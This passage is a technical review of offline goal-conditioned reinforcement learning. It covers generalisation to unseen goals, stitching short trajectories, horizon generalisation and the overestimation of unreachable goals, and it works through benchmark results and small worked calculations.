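The original version of WGCSL gives less weight to goals further along the trajectory. Restoring this weighting also lowered success on unseen goals, from 62.1% to 59.5%, and raised success on seen goals only from 88.1% to 88.4%, so the benchmark version leaves it out.

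GOAT's margin over WGCSL may be somewhat overstated, because Yang and colleagues tuned the strength of the uncertainty weights and of the expectile loss separately for each task group, while WGCSL had no such settings to tune. They describe the best strength for the uncertainty weights as unstable across tasks. The larger effects, from advantage weights and data selection, don't depend on this tuning.

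### Does pessimism prevent generalisation?

Yang and colleagues conclude that pessimistic training inhibits generalisation to unseen goals. Judging by the paths CQL+HER took on the plane, its penalty seems to have ruled out the actions that the new goals required.

The benchmark averages are weaker evidence. CQL+HER and WGCSL keep similar shares of their success on unseen goals, 68% and 70%. WGCSL leads by 19 points on seen goals and 16 on unseen ones, so CQL+HER's disadvantage is already present in the training region.

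Part of the effect remains if we exclude Slide and HandReach. CQL+HER mostly fails at both even on seen goals, so we can learn little from them about how it generalises. In the other six groups, it averages 92.2% on seen goals and 64.1% on unseen ones, against 96.5% and 73.7% for WGCSL, so the gap grows from about 4 points to about 10. The clearest case is lifting an object, where CQL+HER scores 100% at low heights and WGCSL 99%, but CQL+HER trails by 22 points at new heights.

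CQL+HER and WGCSL differ in their whole training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. DDPG+HER is a fairer comparison because it is CQL+HER with the penalty set to zero. DDPG+HER reached 23.7% of unseen goals, so adding the penalty nearly doubled the success rate.

Yang and colleagues also varied the penalty's strength on the plane. With fifty noisy trajectories, success on the larger circle was 16% with no penalty, 75% at the standard strength and 21% at five times that strength. With ten clean trajectories, success stayed below 10% at every strength tested. On the robot tasks, MSG+HER's success on unseen goals also rose and then fell as its pessimism was strengthened, peaking at 43.1% and dropping to 39.4% at the highest setting. Its success on seen goals kept rising.

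Too much pessimism reduces success on new goals, but having none is worse for methods that choose actions by estimated value. Weighted imitation mostly avoids this trade-off because it only copies recorded actions. Even there, biasing value estimates downward can help, as the expectile loss did in GOAT(τ), but adding the CQL penalty to WGCSL did not help.

A later theoretical argument may explain why the penalty is sometimes harmful. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) studies transfer to new environments and concludes that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount. An agent can generalise optimally under any amount of pessimism that preserves the symmetries of the problem, but it may need extra, artificially varied data if the dataset makes the pessimism break them. The open plane has such a symmetry, because rotating the start and the goal together should rotate the correct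 move. Recorded walks that go mostly upwards make the penalty fall mainly on downward moves, which breaks the symmetry. Applying this result to goals is an extrapolation, but it fits CQL+HER's recovery once it had fifty noisy trajectories.

### The generalisation bound

Yang and colleagues support weighted imitation with a theorem. It limits how far the learned policy's value can fall short of an expert's, on average, over the test goals:

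shortfall ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × (imitation error + expert gap + shift + sampling error)

R is the largest possible reward, here 1. The terms in the bracket are:

- **Imitation error:** how much the learned policy differs from the policy it is copying, measured on the training examples. Training reduces this directly.
- **Expert gap:** how much the copied policy differs from the true expert. The recorded behaviour is imperfect, and advantage weights and data selection bring it closer to the expert's.
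- **Shift:** how much the training and test distributions differ over pairs of start and goal. It is twice the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of pairs.
- **Sampling error:** √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of training examples, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. It shrinks as the dataset grows, which is the paper's justification for relabelling.

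The theorem assumes that one expert policy is right for both the training and test goals. This assumption is reasonable on an open plane, where the expert always heads for the goal.

The experiments use γ = 0.98, so (1 − γ)² is 0.0004 and the factor in front of the bracket is 5,000. In this paper, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, and no policy can fall short of the expert by more than 50.

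Suppose the training and test pairs don't overlap, as when all recorded goals are on the right and all test goals are on the left. The set of all training pairs has probability 1 in training and 0 in the test, so the shift is 2. Even if every other term is zero, the bound is 5,000 × 2 = 10,000, or 200 times the worst possible result. The bound is true but uninformative, because even a policy that failed every time would satisfy it.

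A little overlap between the two distributions doesn't make the bound useful. The bound drops below 50 only if the bracket is below 0.01. The distributions can then differ by at most half a percentage point on any set of pairs, so the test goals are hardly unseen.

The paper's second theorem motivates the uncertainty weights. If nothing is known about the test goals, a uniform training distribution minimizes the worst-case shift, so rare pairs should get more weight. But reweighting can't add goals that are missing from the data. Suppose 70% of the training goals lie in region A, 20% in B, 10% in C and none in D. Reweighting can give A, B and C a third of the weight each. This lowers the shift from 1.8 to 1.33 for a test on C alone, but the shift for a test on D stays at 2 because D has no training goals to reweight.

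Yet GOAT reached most of the goals in regions like D. The bound can't explain this because it has no term for how the network extrapolates. The likelier explanation is that the correct action on an open table is a simple function of where things are, which a network can extrapolate to new regions, as the previous section described. The weights add no new goals to the data, but they may help the network learn that function more accurately, particularly for distant goals.

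### Adding goals and planning ahead

Other methods add goals during training. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) train a policy on imagined outcomes that combine recorded behaviour in new ways. This improved plain imitation on OGBench's stitching tasks.

*GOPlan* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses learned models of how the world responds to actions. It simulates trajectories from recorded states to goals taken from the same or other recorded trajectories, discards those on which the models' predictions differ too much, and trains the policy on the rest. A variant called GOPlan2 also uses the models to plan at test time, so it can aim directly for a goal that was never in the data.

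On four of the robot benchmark's task groups, GOPlan2 earned nearly 20% more reward than WGCSL on average. Almost all of this gain came from planning at test time, since GOPlan without it did about as well as WGCSL. WGCSL beat both GCSL and a pessimistic method called Actionable Models in every group, which matches that part of the earlier ranking.

The comparison with GOAT is less reliable. Wang and colleagues copied GOAT's results from the original paper but reran the other methods, and the two sets of results don't match. On pushing from right to right, a seen task, WGCSL earned an average reward of 38.0 in the original experiments and 26.1 in the new ones. The new runs also show almost no drop from seen to unseen tasks, whereas the original ones show a large drop. The conditions evidently differed, so these results don't establish whether GOPlan2 generalises better than GOAT.

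### A doorway missing from the data

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested what happens when no training trajectory connects the start to the goal. In each test, a point starts in one of two rooms joined by a single door and must reach a goal in the other room. About a third of the trajectories pass through the door in one training dataset, and none do in the other.

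| Method | Some trajectories use the door | No trajectory uses the door |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning | 86% | 8% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model) | 80% | 34% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |

GCIQL is the goal-conditioned form of implicit Q-learning, which is also the basis of IQL+HER. HIQL uses one policy to choose nearby subgoals and another to reach them, and CRL learns which states tend to follow which. All three did well until the test paired a start with a goal in the other room and that pairing was absent from the training data. HILP learns an embedding in which distance matches the number of steps between states, along with a policy that can move in any direction within that embedding. It doesn't need training on a particular pairing of start and goal, and its performance did not drop.

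That advantage disappeared on new maze layouts. Sobal and colleagues trained the same methods on 5 to 40 layouts and tested them on others, giving each agent a picture of the maze from above. Every method could reach 100% success on a single fixed layout. On new layouts, only PLDM succeeded reliably, even after training on just five mazes, while HILP and the other methods failed. PLDM searches for actions that its model predicts will lead to an embedding close to the goal's. The model needs to capture only how the agent moves and where walls stop it, and PLDM uses it to plan a new route each time. This planning made PLDM about 100 times slower to run than the other methods.

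### Random mazes

Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) ran a harder test on new layouts in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*. They added randomly generated mazes to OGBench, trained each method on one layout and tested it on five others without further training. The agent was either a point or a simulated four-legged "ant", which has to coordinate its joints to walk.

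In the new mazes, each method had substantial help from a planner and 50,000 sample states of the maze. For most methods, the planner linked neighbouring states into a graph, found the shortest route to the goal, and gave the policy a point along that route as its next target. The policy therefore never had to find a route across the maze itself.

The table averages the four datasets of purposeful movement for each agent. Each cell gives success on the training layout, then on new layouts.

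| Method | Point | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| GCIQL | 34% / 90% | 39% / 6% |
| QRL | 86% / 77% | 63% / 0% |
| CRL | 15% / 0% | 60% / 18% |
| HIQL | 59% / 4% | 86% / 4% |
| HILP | 42% / 0% | 65% / 10% |
| USB+ATR | 72% / 41% | 67% / 66% |

QRL builds the triangle inequality into its value function. USB+ATR, Abbasfar and colleagues' own method, learns skills that depend only on the parts of the state that affect movement, such as the ant's posture. These skills are meant to ignore the ant's position in the maze, so a skill such as walking in one direction should work in any maze.

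HIQL was the best method for the ant on the training layout but one of the worst on new layouts. Across all the datasets, including some of near-random movement, its average fell from 62.6% to 3.1%. The planner can't fully explain the drop, because HIQL also used it on the training layout. The policy had probably tied its movements to particular places, so it still turned left where it used to, even when the new maze had a wall there.

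The two figures in a cell aren't strictly comparable. With the point, GCIQL rose from 34% on the training layout to 90% on the random layouts, which may have been easier for it. Abbasfar and colleagues attribute the success of GCIQL and QRL in the point mazes to the planner, since two coordinates describe a point completely and a graph of nearby coordinates makes a good map. Two states of the ant can be close in position but far apart in posture, and both methods nearly always failed with it.

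In a separate experiment, the skills stayed frozen while a new controller learned to choose among them by practising in the new maze. HILP then averaged 52% and USB+ATR 83%. HILP's skills were evidently still useful in a new maze, but the controller needed several hundred thousand steps of practice to learn how to combine them.

### Does the ranking of methods still hold?

Neither maze study tested WGCSL, GOAT, GoFAR or CQL+HER, so they don't directly show whether the robot benchmark's ranking holds on new layouts. The closest comparison is between two implicit Q-learning methods, IQL+HER and GCIQL. IQL+HER came fourth out of eleven on unseen goals in the robot benchmark, close behind WGCSL. In the maze studies, GCIQL scored 22% when the data left out the doorway, and in new mazes it scored 6% with the ant but 90% with the point. A good result on new target positions evidently doesn't guarantee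 one when the route changes.

In Wang and colleagues' reruns, weighted imitation still did better than plain imitation at reaching new positions in a familiar workspace. The reruns used the same kind of robot-arm tasks, which Park and colleagues describe as relatively simple. In the mazes, the ranking of methods depended on the test. HILP was perfect in the missing-doorway test but failed on new layouts. Only PLDM was reliable on new layouts, though it was the weakest method when data were plentiful.

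## Can practice on nearby goals teach an agent to reach distant ones?

A long trip can consist entirely of familiar parts. In the example maze, recorded walks cover both halves of the route from the west room to the east room, but none goes all the way. Some agents succeed on trips several times longer than any in their training, though their success usually falls with distance. It also depends on how they learned and whether they can already make short trips everywhere along the route.

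### Why imitation need not stitch

Suppose the dataset contains two trajectories:

- A → B → C
- D → B → E

Suppose one recorded trajectory goes from A through B to C, and another goes from D through B to E. Hindsight relabelling turns the first into examples of going from A to B, A to C and B to C, and the second into examples of going from D to B, D to E and B to E. At test time, the agent starts at A and must reach E. It should go to B and then to E, and the data contain both steps. But imitation only teaches the network to repeat what a recorded trajectory did on its way to the goal, and no trajectory went from A to E. If every recorded trajectory that leaves A heads towards B, the network will probably do the same. If others leave A in different directions, nothing in its training teaches it to go from A towards B when the goal is E.

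More data from the same sources won't supply the missing pairs of starting state and goal. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* gives an example with five states and two data-collecting policies, one of which goes from state 2 to state 3 and the other from state 3 to state 4. Neither ever goes from 2 to 4, however many trajectories it records. An agent that copied a random mixture of the two policies would sometimes get from 2 to 4, so the data contain the necessary information. But supervised learning's guarantees only cover test examples from the training distribution, in which the pair (2, 4) has probability zero.

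Earlier results had suggested that imitation could stitch, but the same paper found that most start–goal pairs in a popular set of maze tests were already in the training data. So it introduced new datasets in which each data-collecting policy stays in its own region of the maze, and tested agents on trips between regions. Two supervised methods struggled: RvS, which uses a plain network, and Decision Transformer, which also takes the history of states and actions as input. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

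Changing the goals did raise RvS's success on five of six maze tasks. In the example above, the step from A has B as one of its relabelled goals. The training procedure finds another trajectory that passes through or near B and picks a later state from that trajectory, such as E. The step from A then becomes an example of how to reach E. Each swap joins only two trajectories, though, and it requires a sensible measure of closeness. If closeness is measured by coordinates, two points on either side of a thin wall count as close, and a swap there would teach the agent to walk into the wall.

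### What temporal-difference learning adds

Temporal-difference learning can connect the two trajectories without swapping goals by hand, because both share the estimate at B. When the goal is E, that estimate is γ, so the step from A to B gets the target γ², as long as training pairs A with E at some point.

With a table of values, temporal-difference learning can exactly stitch two trajectories together if they share a state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that trajectories in realistic tasks almost never do. Paths cross less often when there are more dimensions to move in, so a fly in a room crosses its own path less often than an ant on a sheet of paper. When trajectories don't cross, the network has to connect them by generalising, which means giving similar states similar values. If stitching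 depends partly on generalisation anyway, methods without temporal-difference learning might stitch too. Monte Carlo methods, for example, learn values from what happened later in the same trajectory and never use the estimate at the next state.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid world where the agent picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. The agents trained online, collecting 500 million steps of their own experience. In one task, they practised moving boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter, then were tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With a single box, a temporal-difference method called DQN was almost perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse on the test than in training. With four boxes, DQN's success rate on the test fell to 0%. The agent could have kept to familiar arrangements by moving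 all the boxes to an adjacent quarter first. But if it carried one box straight to the far quarter while the others stayed behind, it created an arrangement it had never seen in training.

A second task avoided unfamiliar arrangements. One of three boxes always started on its target during training, and in the test none did. Most of the Monte Carlo methods also did well here, and larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test for both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods. So some kinds of stitching don't require temporal-difference learning, which also isn't sufficient when there are several objects. It's less clear why larger networks helped here but not with Decision Transformer. These agents learned values from their own experience, whereas Decision Transformer copied actions from a fixed dataset, and either difference could matter.

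### Planning invariance

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a policy that is right for nearby goals must also be right for distant ones. Their answer relies on planning invariance, which means that the policy picks the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w on the way to it:

π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w)

A planner that supplies waypoints is no help to such a policy, because the policy already acts as if it had them.

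A policy that follows shortest-path distances can always have this property. Let d(s,a,g) be the distance from s to g if the first action is a, and let w lie on a shortest path, so that d(s,w) + d(w,g) = d(s,g). If a is a best first action towards w, then d(s,a,w) = d(s,w), and the triangle inequality gives

d(s,a,g) ≤ d(s,a,w) + d(w,g) = d(s,g).

No first action can beat the shortest path, so a is also a best action towards g.

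The rest of the proof works by doubling. Suppose the policy picks a best action from every state for every goal less than 10 steps away. A goal 16 steps away has a waypoint 8 steps along the shortest path. The policy picks the same action for the goal as for the waypoint, and since that action is best for reaching the waypoint, it is also best for reaching the goal. The same holds after each step, so the policy picks a best action for every goal less than 20 steps away. Repeating the argument extends this limit to 40 steps, then 80, and to 1,280 after seven doublings in total.

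The starting assumption is demanding because the policy must be right about all nearby goals from every state, and there must be no relevant states outside the set it has mastered. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude completely unseen states. Their argument therefore covers the trip from the west room to the east room, but not a trip to the north room, where the agent has never made even a short trip. They use a random policy to show that invariance alone doesn't make a policy useful. A random policy behaves the same way whatever the goal is, so it is perfectly invariant to planning, but it often misses even nearby goals.

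The proof also assumes a policy that follows the true distances, while a trained network has only estimates. A quasimetric network's estimates always obey the triangle inequality, so its estimate for a whole trip can't exceed the sum of its estimates for the parts. But the estimate can still be too short. For example, a network might output the correct distance for goals up to 10 steps away and 10 for every goal beyond that. These outputs obey the triangle inequality, but from 100 steps away every action appears equally good, so the policy can't use them to choose actions that lead towards the goal. The network's structure rules out some wrong estimates, but it still has to learn long distances from training.

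### How much success survives each doubling

Real agents lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. If an agent always reaches goals at distance c₀, and η stays constant, its success rate is η at twice that distance, η² at four times, and η^k after k doublings.

They also define a quantity called "reach", which is the area under the curve of success against distance, measured in units of c₀. The stretch up to c₀ contributes 1. Between c₀ and 2c₀, success is at least η (assuming that more distant goals are never easier), so that stretch contributes at least η. The next stretch is twice as wide, with a success rate of at least η², and so on. In the worst case,

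reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η × (1 + 2η + (2η)² + …).

The series in the bracket adds up to 1/(1 − 2η) if η is below 0.5, and grows without limit otherwise. So for η below 0.5,

reach = 1 + η/(1 − 2η).

| η | Reach | Success at 2 times the distance | At 8 times | At 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 40% | 6.4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
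| 0.8 | Infinite | 80% | 51% | 33% |

An agent can have infinite reach and still rarely get to distant goals. At η = 0.5, each stretch is twice as wide as the one before and has half the success rate, so every stretch adds another 0.5 to the total. But the agent reaches a goal 32 times farther away only about 3% of the time. The total is infinite because it adds up small chances over an unlimited range of distances, which no real maze has. η^k is more useful for judging whether the agent will reach a particular goal.

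Myers and colleagues estimated η in a simple maze. They first tried a table of distances measured from random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of start–goal pairs appeared together in any walk. They then replaced d(s,g) with d(s,w) + d(w,g) wherever that was shorter, and repeated this until nothing changed. The resulting policy succeeded almost equally often at all distances. This is unsurprising because the procedure is close to a standard shortest-path algorithm, but it confirms that short trips can contain enough information for long ones.

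The results were less complete with neural networks. Networks that measure the straight-line (L2) distance between a state's vector and a goal's vector had an η of about 0.5, while CMD-1, which uses a quasimetric network, reached about 0.8. A network with no built-in distance measure did worse than the L2 networks. Apart from the random policy, methods with higher η gained less from a planner, as the theory predicts. That comparison covers only a handful of methods in one maze, so it is fairly weak evidence that planning invariance causes the better results.

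They then trained a simulated ant with eight joints only on goals within 10 metres of the start and tested it on more distant ones. Some success carried over to the distant goals, and both the training method and the network design affected how much, but no method generalised perfectly. In two harder settings, an ant in a winding corridor and a humanoid, CMD-1 again had a higher η than a standard network. The researchers calculated η by comparing success at 5 and 10 metres, 15 and 30 metres, and 25 and 50 metres. The first comparison lies entirely within the training range. Because η is a ratio, the last could give a high value even if the agent rarely reached the goal. For example, a drop in success from 4% to 3% gives an η of 0.75.

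The advantage of quasimetric networks also doesn't hold everywhere. In the box-moving grid world, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that switching to a quasimetric distance slowed learning and lowered success. They suspect this is because every trip takes the same number of steps in both directions, so allowing for asymmetry makes the distance harder to learn without any benefit.

### Training on imagined goals

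Lawson and colleagues kept the policy's training method and changed its goals, as the swapping procedure does, but they generated the new goals with a learned model. Their geometric horizon model takes a state and an action and generates a state the agent might be in some time later. It jumps directly to that state, whereas an ordinary world model predicts one step at a time and can accumulate errors. The length of the jump is random, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, so the average is 1/(1 − γ) steps. For the point mazes, they used γ = 0.998, which gives an average of 500 steps.

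The model learns much as a temporal-difference value does. For a recorded step from s to s′, it learns to generate s′ a fraction 1 − γ of the time, and otherwise whatever it currently generates from s′. In the earlier example, the data contain steps from B to both C and E, so the model learns to generate both from B. It then learns to generate both from A, although no trajectory goes from A to E. When the policy trains on these outputs, the step from A to B becomes an example of how to reach E. This process can join any number of trajectories, whereas a swap joins only two.

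At long horizons, the model learns mostly from its own outputs, which may be wrong. Lawson and colleagues therefore combined it with recorded data. Their version moves a random number of steps along the recorded trajectory, then uses the model's output. Half of the policy's training goals came from the model and half from the recordings.

They tested several sources of extra goals on four point mazes, with these average success rates:

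| Source of extra goals | Success |
|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 31% |
| Model trained only on real later states | 37% |
| Model trained only by temporal-difference learning | 45% |
| One-step world model | 46% |
| Swapping goals between nearby trajectories | 50% |
| Combined method (TD-Aug) | 79% |

The model trained on real later states adds little because it generates goals like those already in the data. The gain comes from goals beyond any single trajectory, provided they are generated accurately enough.

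TD-Aug also helped on harder tasks, though it didn't always beat methods that learn a value function. On two ant mazes with camera images, it raised imitation's success from 29% to 56%, but the subgoal method HIQL scored 69%. On three robot-arm tasks, it raised success from 13% to 52%, while GCIQL scored 29%. Each recording in the arm's training data contained a single action, such as moving one block, but the tests required several. Plain imitation scored 44% when trained on the original, longer recordings, so adding imagined goals to the short recordings helped more than using the longer ones.

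Lawson and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model and only generated goals, this kind of training is equivalent to a form of weighted imitation. Each action's weight depends on how likely the combined behaviour of all the data's sources is to reach the goal soon after that action. The policy therefore improves on the recorded behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily find the shortest route.

### The longest mazes in OGBench

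OGBench provides both long and short recorded walks for the same maze, which helps measure how much success drops when a method has to stitch short walks together. Park and colleagues tested six methods. In the largest maze, HIQL's success with the ant was 65% after training on long walks and 2% after training on walks of at most four cells. With the point, HIQL fell from 46% to 0%, while QRL, a quasimetric method, fell only from 68% to 50%. This fits the argument for quasimetrics. But QRL scored 0% with the ant on the short walks, so a suitable distance function isn't enough when the body is hard to control.

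The table compares the best scores at OGBench's release in 2024 with scores from 2026. All the scores are for the largest maze, after training on short walks.

| Agent | Best of six methods at release | TD-Aug (2026) | CFHRL (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 50% (QRL) | 54% | 57% |
| Ant | 2% (HIQL) | – | 0% |
| Humanoid | 3% (HIQL) | – | 0% |

Each of the three scores for the point varied by 8 percentage points or more between training runs, so they are too close to rank. Lawson and colleagues also recorded new walks that end at the goal, because in many of the original walks the agent stays there for a long time.

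CFHRL, a method from *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026), replaces a distant goal with a nearer target, and keeps choosing nearer targets until its value function rates one as close enough to attempt. Ke and colleagues motivate this with a calculation. If a value function's distance estimates have independent random errors of about 10% of the true distance, an agent using them to choose between moving 5 steps towards the goal and 5 steps away from it picks the wrong direction about 0.03% of the time when the goal is 20 steps away, 36% of the time at 200 steps, and 49% at 2,000 steps. A real network probably does better, since its errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar and partly cancel out. Still, the calculation shows why an agent might estimate the distance to a goal roughly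 correctly but move in the wrong direction.

Using more subgoals can lower success. When Ke and colleagues forced CFHRL, trained on long walks, to make exactly three replacements every time, its success with the point fell from 82% to 17%. Each replacement can introduce an error, so the rule for when to stop is important.

CFHRL can control the ant and the humanoid, although it scored 0% with both after training on short walks. When trained on long walks in the same maze, it reached 68% of goals with the ant and 42% with the humanoid. It may have failed with short walks because two walks through the same spot can have the legs in quite different positions, so the agent has to connect them through movements that neither walk contains.

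### New combinations of buttons

OGBench's puzzle tasks involve a different kind of new pairing. A robot arm faces a grid of buttons, and pressing one changes the colour of that button and its immediate neighbours. The recordings show buttons pressed in random order, and the agent has to produce a given pattern of colours. The agent has seen each press before, but the number of possible patterns grows from 512 on a 3×3 grid to almost 17 million on a 4×6 grid. Some tests on the largest grid require more than 20 presses.

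The best method at release, GCIQL, scored 95% on the 3×3 grid, 26% on 4×4, 14% on 4×5 and 12% on 4×6. Random presses can probably cover most of the 512 patterns on the smallest grid, so GCIQL's high score there needn't involve much generalisation. When the agents received camera images instead of exact positions and colours, a related method reached 60% on the 4×4 grid, so the number of patterns isn't the only difficulty.

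Lawson and colleagues made the 4×4 puzzle harder by recording only one press per trajectory, so every solution with several presses required stitching, but easier by giving the agent a compact description of the goal that left out irrelevant details. TD-Aug solved 40% of these puzzles, compared with 16% for GCIQL under the same conditions. GCIQL's earlier score of 26% is not directly comparable because it came from longer recordings and complete goal states.

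## Why do learned values rate unreachable goals as reachable?

When hindsight relabelling takes every goal from later in the same trajectory, the training data contain many examples of goals that were reached, but none of goals that were unreachable from the starting state. For an unreachable goal, the value network can only extrapolate from the successful examples.

### A corridor with a one-way door

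For example, an agent might move left or right, one cell per step, along a row of five cells numbered 1 to 5. A one-way door lets it go from cell 3 to cell 4 but not back. The agent can never reach cell 1 from cell 4, so the true value V(4,1) is 0.

Suppose the recorded walks include the shortest route between every pair of cells that has one, and training takes goals only from the current cell or later in the same walk. There are 25 possible pairs of start and goal, and 19 of them can appear in training. The other six start in cell 4 or 5 and have their goal in cell 1, 2 or 3. In all 19 training pairs, the number of steps is just the difference between the cell numbers. With γ = 0.9, the formula V = 0.9^|s − g| therefore fits every training example exactly. For the six missing pairs, it gives these values:

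| Start | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | True value for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cell 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0 |

A function that gave 0 for these pairs would have the same training loss. Plain distance is simpler because it needs no exception for the door, so a network is likely to learn something close to it. Recording more walks won't help, because even a million would contain only the same 19 pairs.

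Temporal-difference learning doesn't solve this by itself, because the result also depends on which goals training uses. Wang, Jin and Montana (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning*, train a value network by temporal differences but take every goal from later in the same trajectory. In the corridor, their network would never get a target for V(4,1). The resulting error would do little harm in their method, which is a form of weighted imitation, but it would do much more harm in a planner that used the network to decide whether to attempt cell 1.

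### What random goals correct

Drawing goals at random from the whole dataset fills this gap. A temporal-difference update of V(4,1) needs only the recorded steps out of cell 4 and the network's own estimates at the cells they lead to. Stepping right leads to cell 5, and trying to step left leaves the agent in cell 4. Neither cell is the goal, so the new value is 0.9 times the larger of V(4,1) and V(5,1).

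If the network's initial values are based on plain distance, the first round lowers V(4,1) from 0.73 to 0.66, and each further round multiplies it by 0.9. The value is 0.25 after ten rounds and below 0.01 after 41. It shrinks because no step on the right-hand side of the door reaches cell 1, even though no training example labels the goal as unreachable. On the left-hand side, steps from cell 2 reach cell 1, which keeps V(2,1) at 0.9 and V(3,1) at 0.81.

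This correction can be slow. With γ = 0.99, the same fall to below 0.01 takes more than 450 rounds. The calculation also assumes a table with a separate entry for each pair, but a network uses the same weights for all pairs. Cells 3 and 4 are neighbours, so training the network to output 0.81 for V(3,1) can raise V(4,1) again.

Yang and colleagues found a version of this problem in the grid worlds of *SUN*. When the state and the goal passed through the same first layers, the network represented similar-looking tiles similarly. It then assigned non-zero values to nearby goals that were unreachable. Learning accurate values required separate layers for the state and the goal, even though half of the training pairs already had randomly drawn goals.

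Random sampling also can't draw a goal that isn't in the dataset. Suppose a user sets the goal to position 3.5, inside the door frame, where the agent can never stop. From cell 3, the goals on either side have values of 1 and 0.9, so a smooth network will output about 0.95 for the point between them. Both neighbouring values are correct, so training longer on real goals would not change them.

### Choosing the best of several wrong values

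Random goals may not bring the value to zero even for a real state, because the update uses the highest action value at the next state. Suppose a goal is unreachable, so each of four actions has a true value of 0, and the network's estimate for each one is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The errors average out to zero. But the highest of the four estimates is too low only if all four are, which happens one time in 16, so on average the highest estimate is

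0.1 × 15/16 − 0.1 × 1/16 = 0.0875.

The next update uses this inflated number as its target, and the update after that adds another error. If every round draws new errors, the value v stops changing when v = 0.9 × (v + 0.0875), which gives v = 0.79, higher than the 0.73 that plain distance gave for cell 1. Real errors differ in size and are not independent, so the exact figure means little, but small errors that average zero can keep an unreachable goal's value far above zero.

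At γ = 0.99 the same calculation gives 8.7, although no true value can exceed 1. *SUN* uses two safeguards against overestimation in its grid worlds. The first caps the highest action value at 1, which would still allow the value of 0.79. The second is Double DQN, which uses one network to pick the best action and another copy to supply that action's value. An overestimate in one copy then has less effect unless the other copy shares it.

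### Contrastive training and the missing failures

Contrastive methods, such as the CRL method in the maze tests, learn which states tend to follow which. For each recorded state and action, the training procedure picks a number of steps h with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1). The state h steps later is the right answer, goals from other examples are wrong answers, and the network learns to score the right one higher. The score reflects the share of the agent's discounted future that it spends at the goal. Unlike γ^d, this share increases the longer the agent stays there.

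Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, showed in August 2026 that this training overestimates values when a fall or a collision ends the run. Suppose the run has L more steps before the failure. The chance that a randomly chosen h falls within those steps is

Z = (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(L−1)) = 1 − γ^L.

The remaining probability, γ^L, falls on steps that the failure prevented, and the true value should count those steps as time away from the goal. Standard contrastive training leaves them out and draws h only from the steps that exist, which in effect divides each existing step's probability by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. If the goal's true share of the future is μ, the network therefore learns μ/Z, which is too high by a factor of 1/Z. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.6 for a run that fails after 100 steps, 10.5 after 10 steps and 100 after a single step.

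The inflation can reverse the ranking of two actions. For example, one action gets a robot to its goal at step 2, but the robot falls after step 10. The other gets the robot there at step 20, and it then stays at the goal.

| Action | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at step 2, falls after step 10 | 0.086 | 0.90 |
| Arrives at step 20, never falls | 0.83 | 0.83 |

This error applies to goals that the agent reaches shortly before it fails. It doesn't explain why cell 1 looks reachable from cell 4, because dividing by Z can't turn a zero into a positive number.

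Li and colleagues correct it in two places. They weight each training example by its Z, so short runs no longer count as much as long ones. They also train a small network to predict Z for each state and action. When training the policy, they add log Z to the score, which amounts to multiplying the learned value by Z. On twelve simulated tasks with runs of up to 1,000 steps, the average time at the goal rose in every task, for example from 277 to 684 steps for an ant-like robot and from 22 to 266 for a humanoid. Most of the gain came from the log Z term. In a separate humanoid test with smaller networks, the weights alone raised the time at the goal from 14 to 28 steps, and log Z alone raised it to 289.

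The share of runs that reached the goal at least once rose in seven tasks and fell in five, so the clearest benefit was that the robots survived longer. Because these results measure behaviour, they support the explanation of the inflated values only indirectly.

### An evaluator that rejects targets

Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2025) developed an evaluator for agents that set their own intermediate targets, using a generator network to propose states and a planner to choose among them. Zhao and colleagues classify each proposed state as reachable from the agent's current state, real but currently out of reach, or impossible. If the evaluator accepts an unreachable target, the planner can plan a route through it. Rejecting a reachable target is also harmful, because the planner may choose a riskier alternative.

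Their main test is a 12-by-12 grid world in which a figure has to find a sword and a shield, in either order, and then defeat a monster. The episode ends if the figure touches lava or approaches the monster without both items. The figure can't put either item down, so picking one up works like the one-way door. A figure with only the sword can never reach a state in which it has only the shield.

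Relabelling with later states means that a figure that has the sword is paired only with goals in which it still has the sword. Adding earlier states from the same episode would supply goals with no items. Goals with only the shield have to come from other episodes, because in an episode where the figure picks up the sword first, it never has only the shield.

About 3% of the generator's proposals were impossible states, and about 5% were real states that were currently out of reach. A plan that used three proposals drawn at random would contain at least one unreachable state 22% of the time. The rate can be higher when a planner picks the most promising route, because a route through an unreachable state can seem short if the value function overrates that state.

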